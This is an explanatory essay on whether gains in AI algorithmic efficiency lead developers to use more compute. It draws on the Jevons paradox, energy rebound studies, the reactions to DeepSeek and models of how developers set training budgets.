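# Do gains in AI algorithmic efficiency expand to match the available compute?

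## What is algorithmic efficiency, and what would it mean for it to match compute?

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a leading language model takes 10²⁵ FLOP or more. AI developers have used more compute nearly every year since the early 2010s, while also learning to reach any given level of performance with less of it. Researchers disagree about how these two trends affect each other, and many forecasts about AI depend on the answer.

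Developers put compute to three uses. Training compute goes into producing one model for release. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, many of which fail, through small trial runs and comparisons between designs. Inference compute runs the finished model, and using more of it can also improve the answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Many of the same chips can do all three kinds of work, so compute that a developer saves on training may go to experiments or inference instead. Outsiders have their best data on training compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) had to piece together a figure for OpenAI's combined training and experiment compute from tax filings and outside estimates of its spending.

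More training compute produces better models, and the improvement is surprisingly regular. A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to its size and the compute and data used to train it. Researchers fit the curve to results from a series of increasingly large models trained with the same recipe. In one common form, multiplying compute by a given factor always improves performance by the same amount, so going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP improves a model about as much as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed this form in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family.

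A scaling law holds for one training recipe, and a better recipe shifts the curve. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. In an early measurement in 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI looked for the later training run that used the least compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They found that EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They compared the effect to a change in the value of money. A unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, so comparisons across years have to adjust for the difference, as they do with dollars.

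Algorithmic progress is growth in this efficiency over time. The name is a little misleading because better training data also reduces the compute needed. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for that reason, and suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that data may account for most of the gains. Cheaper chips do not count as algorithmic progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the number of operations a dollar buys from the performance a developer gets out of those operations. Cost figures tend to combine the two. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 through both better hardware and better methods.

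The measure also covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. It needs an earlier model for comparison, so it shows no gain when a system does something for the first time. Yet the OpenAI researchers thought that new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute needed to achieve them.

Two further quantities put methods and compute on one scale. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a procedure for calculating it:

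1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure performance at the same C with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would bring the old method up to the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. Often no one has trained the right comparison model, so researchers can give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests at more than 20.

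That does not make Toolformer as capable as GPT-3 in general. A compute-equivalent gain depends on the test used to measure it, and may also depend on the model's scale. Some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, give a small advantage in small models and a large one in large models, so their gain can't be expressed as a single multiple of training compute. The usual calculation of effective compute leaves this out by treating each gain as the same at every scale.

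### What a developer can do with a threefold gain

Take a developer that trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and suppose its researchers then make their methods three times as efficient.

The developer can train the same model with a third of the compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It can keep to the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year. Or it can decide that training is now a good enough investment to double the budget to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives it an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

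Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the compute needed for a given performance the *access effect*, because it lets in developers who could not afford the old price. They call the rise in what a fixed budget can achieve the *performance effect*, and they treat growth of the budget itself separately, as investment scaling. Because of the access effect, the industry's total compute use can rise even if the developer in the example keeps the whole saving, since three newcomers may each train a model at the new price.

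Economists would describe the developer's choice in terms of the rebound effect, the part of an expected saving that is lost because use increases. Based on the threefold gain alone, the expected saving is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer saves that much, the rebound is zero. If it keeps to the old budget, the rebound is 100%. If it doubles the budget, it uses 1.67 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than it would have with the full saving. That is two and a half times the expected saving, so the rebound is 250%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal.

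In practice, developers mix these options, and they can also move compute between uses. If a lab trains its next model with a third of the compute and uses the other two thirds for experiments, its training compute falls but its total compute use stays the same. Someone who looked only at the training runs would wrongly conclude that the lab was using less compute.

Some gains also limit how a developer can use the savings. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI's Ho cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That is a large saving for anyone who wants to reproduce an existing capability. It helps a frontier developer much less, because that developer has no larger model to copy from and so can't turn the saving into a proportional advance in capability.

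### The demand claim and the supply claim

People who say that efficiency and compute "go together" may mean either of two things.

The demand claim is that developers spend what they save through efficiency gains on more compute. It was widely discussed in early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched comparable models with about a tenth of their training compute and some commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that spending will probably rise instead, because a better method raises the return on a large training run and cheaper AI services attract more buyers.

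The supply claim is instead that more compute brings about more efficiency. One reason is that researchers must run experiments to develop and check their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) emphasises, so a lab with more machines should find more improvements. Another is that, if the important improvements are scale-dependent, a developer gets more out of its existing methods by training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of its estimated efficiency gains to scale-dependent improvements.

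Whitfill and colleagues write the experimental version of the supply claim as an equation, which they borrow from the economics of research. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experiment compute,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ determines how much extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. If experiment compute (E) grows at a constant rate, efficiency (A) eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. Efficiency "matches" compute in the sense that their growth rates stay in fixed proportion, even if efficiency grows more slowly. If λ/β were one half, efficiency would double each time experiment compute quadrupled. If experiment compute stopped growing, growth in efficiency would fade towards zero.

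The demand claim and the supply claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a few hundred people working at whiteboards develop better methods, at a pace that extra compute doesn't change. If each new method makes large training runs more attractive, so that developers order more chips, then only the demand claim is true. Now suppose developers order chips because chips are getting cheaper and their rivals are ordering them, and they would order just as many if methods stopped improving. If the new chips let researchers run thousands of extra experiments, and efficiency rises as a result, then only the supply claim is true.

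Compute and efficiency rise together in both cases. They would also rise together if neither affected the other but growing investment in AI paid for both chips and researchers. If both claims are true, there is a feedback loop. The OpenAI researchers noticed part of it in 2020, when they observed that more efficient methods let researchers run more experiments for the same money, much as extra compute would.

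Two trends that rise together are consistent with almost any causal relationship between them. The Epoch AI essay on DeepSeek relies heavily on the fact that spending on AI compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while efficiency improved quickly. It argues that spending would have fallen if efficiency gains depressed it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that efficiency must shrink the market for chips, but it is much weaker evidence that efficiency *raised* spending, which may have grown for other reasons and might have grown even faster without the gains.

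Ho and colleagues faced a similar problem. Compute and methods have improved so closely together that it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to better models. They therefore compared models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, which isolates the effect of compute. Such comparisons cannot show where the methods came from. That requires a case in which either compute or efficiency changed and nothing else would have changed the other, such as a sudden jump in efficiency or a group of researchers losing access to chips.

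### Why it matters for forecasts

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to extend the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency separately and multiply them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If efficiency grows threefold a year, which is within the report's range, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. As long as both trends hold, the forecast is the same whether or not one drives the other.

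The two views lead to different forecasts when compute growth changes. Suppose money or electricity runs short and the growth of all compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. A forecaster who treats efficiency as an independent trend keeps it growing threefold a year and predicts that effective compute will grow about 13,600-fold over five years. A forecaster who accepts the strict form of the supply claim also halves efficiency growth on that scale and predicts about 870-fold. Their forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 16, even though they agree about the past and the slowdown.

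Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, assuming that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on growth in compute. Task length, measured by how long the work takes skilled humans, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continued, agents would reach month-long tasks in 2029. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the date moves to 2033. Some of that delay would occur even if efficiency grew independently of compute, because training compute would still be growing more slowly. The rest comes from the assumed link between efficiency and compute, which the calculation does not test.

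If the demand claim is right, developers buy compute because better methods keep making it more valuable. A slowdown in research would then also slow purchases, and a forecaster who held the compute trend fixed would again be too optimistic. The supply claim is probably more pressing for governments. Some hope to limit dangerous AI by controlling access to chips, but algorithmic progress weakens these controls by reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If algorithmic progress itself needs compute, restricting chips also slows that progress.

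On another view, efficiency could grow independently of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that research effort can substitute for compute in AI research more easily than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. If AI systems come to supply that effort in bulk, efficiency might accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, and forecasts that tied it to compute would be too low.

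## When does efficiency raise the use of a resource instead of lowering it?

### Jevons and coal

In the 1860s many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of coal. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better engines would use it up faster. Many others thought coal consumption could stay level or fall while industry grew, because better engines and furnaces would get more work out of each ton.

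Much of Jevons's evidence came from the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine let steam press directly on the water it was pumping, which wasted so much heat that the engine was too expensive to run. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Thomas Newcomen put a piston between the steam and the water, which let some mine owners drain flooded pits at a profit where coal was very cheap. John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design, James Watt more than doubled it again, and each improvement made the engine worth running in more places.

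Jevons tracked these improvements by the weight of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. The figure was 5.6 million pounds for the average engine in 1769, 21.6 million for Watt's engine of 1776 and 80 million for the best engine of 1859. Jevons indicated with a question mark that the last figure may be based on a heavier bushel, but even then the gain is more than tenfold.

Jevons's mechanism works through prices. If ironmasters learn to smelt iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the added furnaces more than make up for the coal saved in each one. Jevons admitted that this might not always happen within a single industry. But cheaper iron also helps other industries that burn coal, and he expected those to raise total coal use if ironmaking did not.

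Jevons's most striking case was Scotland, where ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount. Total coal consumption then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting probably doesn't explain all of that growth, and a passage Jevons quotes on the iron trade attributes only "some part" of it to fuel-saving furnaces.

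Jevons made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. If households used less of it, he thought, most of the coal saved would stay in the ground for later generations. A family that can heat its rooms with half the coal does not want them twice as warm. Industrial power was different because many more uses would become practical if it were cheaper. Among his examples were steam ploughs, sewage pumping and steamships, which he expected to spread once engines burned less coal.

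In January 2025, amid the alarm over DeepSeek, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote online that the Jevons paradox had struck again and that the use of AI would "skyrocket". Digitopoly's column *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) points out that the reasoning supports only a weaker conclusion, that extra demand works against the saving without necessarily outweighing it. Nadella's prediction could also come true without any increase in compute if efficiency rose faster than use.

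### How strongly must demand respond?

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it *e*. Suppose that a service, such as answers from an AI model, takes nothing but compute to produce. Let *p* be the price of a unit of compute and *A* the amount of service that a unit of compute yields. A unit of the service then costs *p*/*A*. If *e* is constant, buyers will purchase a quantity *S* of the service, where

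$$S \propto \left(\frac{p}{A}\right)^{-e}$$

Producing that quantity takes *S*/*A* units of compute, so the compute used, *C*, is

$$C \propto p^{-e}A^{e-1}$$

Greater efficiency multiplies the amount of service people buy by *A* to the power *e*, but it divides the compute needed for each unit by *A*, so total compute rises only if *e* is greater than 1. The table gives the results when efficiency doubles and the price of compute stays the same, with each quantity's old level set to 1.

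| Elasticity *e* | Service bought | Compute used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

The expected saving here is half the old compute. For very small improvements, the rebound equals the elasticity, so an *e* of 0.5 means a rebound of 50%. The two numbers differ more as the improvement gets larger, except at *e* = 1, where the rebound is always 100%. A developer that doubles its training budget after a threefold gain in efficiency is behaving as if *e* were about 1.6.

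Unlike better methods, cheaper chips do not reduce the number of operations that a task requires, so a fall in *p* raises the use of compute whenever *e* is above zero. Spending on compute is *p* times *C*, which is proportional to (*A*/*p*) to the power *e* − 1, so halving chip prices has the same effect on spending as doubling efficiency. Economists can therefore use their long record of falling hardware prices to infer the effect of better software. If spending rose because computing got cheaper, then *e* was above 1, and better software would have raised the use of compute too.

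The formula assumes that compute is the whole cost of the service. If compute is only half the cost, a one percent gain in efficiency lowers the price of the service by half a percent, and *e* has to exceed 2 before compute use rises. In general, *e* has to exceed 1 divided by compute's share of the cost. The formula also assumes that the price of compute is fixed. If chipmakers can't expand production quickly, a surge in demand will push up *p*, and developers will get less extra compute than the table shows.

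### Substitutes and complements

Epoch AI frames the same question in terms of what else people could buy. AI is a *gross substitute* for other goods if buyers spend a larger share of their money on AI when it gets cheaper. It is a *gross complement* if they spend a smaller share on it, even though they may use more of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of AI to other goods when their relative price changes by one percent. It is above 1 for gross substitutes and below 1 for gross complements.

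Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, connect σ to the price elasticity. They consider a market in which buyers divide a fixed budget between the output of AI and the output of people. If *r* is the share of the budget that goes to AI, then

$$e = \sigma - (\sigma - 1)r$$

As long as people still have some of the market, *e* exceeds 1 exactly when σ does. With σ at 2, *e* falls from 1.9 when AI has a tenth of the market to 1.1 when it has nine tenths, because AI has less human work left to displace. With σ at 0.5, making AI almost free would shrink its share of spending towards zero.

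Narayanan and Pace then assume that σ rises steadily as models improve, so AI begins as a complement and later becomes a substitute. They have no measurements of σ, so the model cannot predict whether or when this will happen. It does imply that anyone who invokes Jevons has to believe AI can replace human work well enough that customers switch to it when its price falls. The model also assumes a fixed budget, which excludes economic growth that could keep the use of AI rising after it had captured the whole market.

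Epoch AI considers the extreme case of substitution, in which AI could do every paid task. Businesses would then have reason to spend their wage bills on compute instead. Wages make up about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), whereas computing hardware of all kinds accounted for about 0.6% in early 2025, so spending on compute could rise a hundredfold even if the economy didn't grow. But if AI stalled at the level of chatbots, Epoch AI would expect the market to saturate and spending on compute to fall as methods improved.

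### What economists have measured for energy

The narrowest measure for energy is the direct rebound, such as the extra driving people do after buying a more efficient car. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed the estimates for rich countries that they considered most reliable and found direct rebounds of about 5% to 40% for petrol and electricity, with most below 25%. When an experimenter gave households more efficient washing machines, for example, the implied elasticity of clothes washing was only 0.06. Drivers in Germany responded much more to fuel costs than drivers in the United States, perhaps because they had better public transport.

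Most of these estimates cover the short or medium run. The long-run response is probably larger, because people have time to replace their cars or move house, but it is much harder to measure.

Direct rebound also leaves out the rest of the economy. A driver who saves money on fuel may spend it on a flight. Lower demand for oil also reduces its price, which encourages other people to burn more. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this price effect cancels 20% to 30% of the savings in oil markets. It can never cancel all of them, because the price stays down only while total demand is lower than before. For efficiency to raise total energy use, it would have to speed up economic growth or draw activity into energy-intensive industries, as Jevons described. Gillingham and colleagues found no convincing evidence of an effect that large. Their guess, which they described as subjective, was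 that the total rebound seldom exceeds 60%.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) were more worried about rebound. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, they reviewed 21 studies that used computer models of whole economies to compare energy use with and without an efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58%. It was 71% in 12 studies that used other methods, including statistical analysis of historical data.

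Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. One team modelled a 5% efficiency gain across Scottish industry and estimated a rebound above 130%, while another modelled the same gain for the whole United Kingdom and got about 30%. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of power to England and Wales, so Scottish generators can find many more customers by cutting their prices. The United Kingdom as a whole exports little, so demand for its electricity is far less elastic.

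Some estimates for individual countries are implausible, such as −2,716% for Brazil. Gillingham and colleagues argue that a modeller can get nearly any result by choosing the right assumptions about substitution. This is a fair criticism of the simplest models, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones. One of the studies that Brockway and colleagues trust most relies on fewer such assumptions. It used US data from 1973 to 2016 and estimated a rebound of about 100% after four years. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the rebound is below 100% in rich countries.

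Several things make a partial rebound likely there. Most people in rich countries already heat and light their homes as much as they want, and a driver's free time limits how far cheaper fuel can increase driving. Energy is also useful only alongside other things, such as machines and workers, which do not get cheaper when the machines use less of it. And energy is often a small part of the cost of what it helps produce.

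Rebound can be much larger among poorer people, who have more unmet needs. One study cited in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimated a rebound of 50% to 200% for lighting in poor rural households in India during the 1990s. But Gillingham and colleagues' broader set of estimates for developing countries mostly resembled those for rich countries, though the underlying data were of low quality.

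Fouquet and Pearson studied three centuries of British lighting, from tallow candles to electricity. Between 1800 and 2000 the real price of light fell 3,000-fold and total consumption rose 40,000-fold. If price had been the only cause, *e* would have averaged about 1.3. But population and incomes also grew, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the separate effects of price and income in different periods. The price elasticity climbed to 1.7 in the late nineteenth century, when gas and kerosene were bringing artificial light to people who had had little of it, then fell rapidly in the twentieth. Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, found that the response to price also generally grew and then shrank for heating and passenger transport in Britain.

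At an elasticity of 1.7, doubling the efficiency of lamps raises fuel use by about 60%. So Jevons was probably right about lighting in his own century, even though Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* finds that efficiency gains in Britain saved energy on balance over the long run. A single elasticity for a resource can be badly misleading, because elasticity changes as people satisfy their existing wants and inventors create new ones. Modern estimates for petrol are therefore a poor guide to AI, unless AI's customers are as close to having all they want as American drivers are.

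### Computing before the AI boom

Computing is a closer precedent than coal or light. According to figures from the economist William Nordhaus that Epoch AI cites, the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, halving about every year and a half.

Americans' spending on computers grew from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, and over the next 25 years the industry grew only modestly in absolute terms. Epoch AI concludes that computing was a gross substitute for other goods in its early decades and has since become a gross complement. It attributes the change to saturation. People who had never owned a mobile phone had a strong reason to buy one, but someone who already has a good phone has little use for a second.

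Prices alone may not account for this pattern. The personal computer and the internet gave people new reasons to buy hardware, and some of the spending around 2000 was a bubble. The later decline in spending as a share of GDP does not mean that people did less computing, since each dollar bought vastly more of it.

An elasticity only slightly below 1 could explain the decline. Suppose that computing became a thousand times cheaper after 2000, and that demand otherwise grew in line with the economy. A fall in the share of GDP from 1% to 0.6% would then imply an *e* of about 0.93. With that elasticity, doubling the efficiency of software would reduce the use of compute by only about 5%. Such saturation would end the Jevons paradox, but developers and their customers would still use nearly all of each gain for more computing.

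Data centres in the 2010s are a popular counterexample to the Jevons paradox, with electricity as the resource and computing as the service. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's data centres ran about 6.5 times as many workloads in 2018 as in 2010, yet used only 6% more electricity. Servers had become more efficient, operators were running more workloads on each machine, and companies had moved work from small server rooms into large facilities that wasted less power on cooling.

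Flat electricity use is consistent with either no rebound or a full one, depending on how many workloads there would have been without the efficiency gain. The electricity needed for each workload fell to about a sixth of its old level. If demand would have grown 6.5-fold anyway, the rebound was zero and efficiency prevented a 6.5-fold increase in electricity use. If demand grew only because of the efficiency gain, electricity use would have fallen by five sixths without that growth, and the rebound was slightly more than 100%. This second case is close to *e* = 1, where the formula predicts flat electricity use.

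The low figure is probably more accurate for savings on electricity alone. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of running a workload, cutting its use to a sixth would lower the total cost by only about 8%, which is very unlikely to produce a 6.5-fold increase in demand. Cheaper hardware and the spread of online services are more likely causes. Compute must be a larger share of the cost of an AI service than electricity is, because the price of compute covers the chips and buildings as well as the power. The same percentage gain in efficiency therefore lowers the service's price more when it saves compute than when it saves only electricity, which gives customers a stronger reason to use more.

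## Why would a developer spend efficiency gains on larger training runs?

### The arguments after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. In his post on the Jevons paradox, reported by GeekWire, Nadella predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of." Analysts at Bank of America similarly predicted, in a note quoted by Fortune (2025), that businesses would use more AI as it became smarter and cheaper.

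Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure, so Nadella had good reason to reassure investors. The argument is also mainly about customers, who would use AI more if it cost less. Greater use would increase the compute needed for inference, but it doesn't explain why a developer would train a larger model.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that every leading developer regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. Most are about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and a few are about 10x. Amodei thinks that a developer will spend at least its original training budget after such a gain, because a more capable model is worth so much. On this view, developers buy as much quality as they can afford, and people who expect savings mistakenly assume that quality stays fixed.

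Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so training it for an eighth of their cost would have been in line with the trend. He expected American companies to adopt any DeepSeek methods they lacked and still spend billions on training.

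Amodei's essay claims that developers put the whole efficiency gain into better models at the old cost, which would be a rebound of 100%. It also makes the stronger claim that efficiency gains typically cause companies "to spend more, not less", which requires a rebound above 100%. Amodei was arguing for restricting chip exports to China, and he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek. The essay doesn't estimate how quickly a model's value rises with its capability.

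Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion in the Epoch AI essay on DeepSeek, but he rejected the comparison with coal, pointing out that no economic law makes the market for AI resemble the market for energy. He based his conclusion on the performance effect and on what he called the substitution effect, in which businesses buy more AI as it becomes a cheaper alternative to other inputs, especially human labour.

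Barnett thought DeepSeek's main innovations would strongly improve performance. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the data a model must keep in memory about earlier text. Barnett expected it, unlike distillation, to help the largest models too.

Pilz and colleagues, who introduced the access and performance effects, describe how the two work together. A large developer is the first to reach a new capability. As efficiency improves, smaller companies can afford to reproduce it, and eventually so can individuals. By then the large developer has used the same improvements to get further ahead. For example, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk,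 Amodei predicted that the same would happen with DeepSeek's models. Several companies would produce models of that quality cheaply, while others, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones.

However, the performance effect only describes what a developer gets from a fixed budget. A developer that can now train a much better model for $100 million may be satisfied with it and not spend more. Predicting whether it will spend more also requires knowing what further improvement would be worth to it.

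### How quickly must value rise?

Neither Amodei nor Barnett states how quickly value has to rise for their conclusion to hold. The following calculation is a simplified illustration, which neither of them uses. Suppose that a developer trains a model with *T* units of compute at a price *p* per unit, and that its algorithmic efficiency is *A*. Its effective compute is then *AT*. If *V*(*AT*) is the money that the model will bring in, the developer chooses *T* to maximise

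$$V(AT) - pT$$

It should keep adding compute until the last unit brings in only as much as it costs, which happens when

$$A\,V'(AT) = p$$

The left-hand side is the marginal value of compute. Doubling *A* has two opposing effects on it. Each unit of compute does twice as much, which makes it more valuable. But the developer also has twice as much effective compute, so a little more of it is usually worth less. The table shows the net effect for three ways value might grow, where *k*, *K* and *c* are constants.

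| Value of the model | Best *T* | Marginal value of compute at the old *T*, after *A* doubles | Best *T* after *A* doubles | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root: *k*√(*AT*) | *k*²*A*/(4*p*²) | 1.41 times as high | 2 times as large | 300% |
| Logarithm: *k* ln(*AT*) | *k*/*p* | unchanged | unchanged | 100% |
| Ceiling: *K* − *c*/(*AT*) | √(*c*/(*pA*)) | half as high | 0.71 times as large | 41% |

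A unit of effective compute costs *p*/*A*, so these results match the earlier formula for a service made only from compute. The square root corresponds to a price elasticity of 2, the logarithm to 1, and the ceiling to 0.5.

All three curves have diminishing returns, yet they lead to very different budgets. The budget depends on how a model's monetary value rises with its capability, so knowing that a scaling law has diminishing returns isn't enough to predict it. Suppose capability rises by one point with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If each point adds the same revenue, value follows the logarithmic curve, and the developer keeps its budget the same as efficiency improves. If each point multiplies revenue by about 3.2, value follows the square-root curve, and the budget doubles when efficiency doubles.

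A much smaller percentage gain per point would still cause a Jevons paradox. If each point added 26% to revenue, doubling efficiency would raise the best *T* by about 8%. If each point multiplied revenue by more than ten, there would be no best budget, and the developer would gain by spending everything it could raise. That is close to how Amodei described the industry in 2025.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If both statements are right, the best budget has no natural limit, and Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. But the post contains no measurement of value, and OpenAI needs investors to believe the claim.

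Amodei was more moderate a year later, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. If it raised that share to 70%, it would have only 1.4 times as much training compute. Because returns are logarithmic, Amodei thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. As in the table's logarithmic case, he expected developers to eventually spend about the same on each new model even as their methods kept improving, but only after the current rapid growth in training runs had levelled off.

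*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) works out a more detailed version of the developer's problem. The developer chooses its model's size, the amount of training data and how much output to sell, and a larger model costs more both to train and to run. Customers will pay more for a better model, but how much more is an assumption. When developers get better at using parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and data at equal rates, Hao and Merrill's upper limit on profitable training spending rises if the price customers will pay grows as a power of quality. The limit falls if that price approaches a ceiling, and the simple illustration gives the same pattern in both cases.

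Hao and Merrill also tried to judge whether developers are overspending on training. They calculated that if the price grows with the logarithm of quality, training spending should grow at most 4.1-fold a year, which is less than the fivefold growth they took from Epoch AI's data. This comparison looks mistaken, because the limit is in dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. Hao and Merrill assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending would have grown about 3.6-fold, which is below the limit. Developers could still be overspending, since Hao and Merrill think a tighter limit is possible.

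Even if each developer cut its budget, the access effect could raise the industry's total budget. In the ceiling case, this would happen if the number of developers grew by more than 41%.

### When chips are in short supply

The table assumes that developers can buy as much compute as they like at a fixed price. But chip factories take years to build, so the number of chips available next month hardly depends on the price. If efficiency doubles and the supply of chips stays the same, developers cannot all use more compute. Instead, bidding moves the price of compute to its new marginal value. The price rises by 41% in the square-root case, stays the same in the logarithmic case, and halves in the ceiling case.

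Better methods can have this effect quickly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that software improvements raise the output of every existing chip at once, whereas hardware improvements arrive only with new chips. In practice, developers have to retrain their models to get some of the benefit, but they can do that much faster than a chipmaker can build a factory.

Rental prices show how tight the chip supply can become. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40%. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, prices for the newer H200 had risen 160% between January and October, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. In late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described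 a sudden surplus.

These price swings are weak evidence about the effect of better training methods. SemiAnalysis attributed the spring shortage to demand for Anthropic's products and for open models, and to newly funded companies looking for chips. Efficiency gains may have contributed by making those products better or cheaper, but we can't tell how much from prices alone. The prices do show that efficiency gains may for a while mostly enrich chip owners.

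### Saturation and shrinking returns

Barnett takes seriously the possibility that the market for AI will saturate, as the market for computers may have done after 2000. Pilz and colleagues give smaller examples. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left little reason to spend more on the problem. A voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words.

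Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue more broadly in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to scale are shrinking. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on training, with a leading developer whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and methods, so effective compute grows about fourfold a year for the meek developer and about fourteenfold for the leader.

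Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They assume that it depends on effective compute *C* as

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No developer can get the loss below 1.7, however much compute it uses. The leader approaches this floor first and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap between them is widest after a little over three years. It then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially and the meek developer's never changes. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap is widest after about ten years.

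The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) had been catching up with the best models overall. When they grouped models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing.

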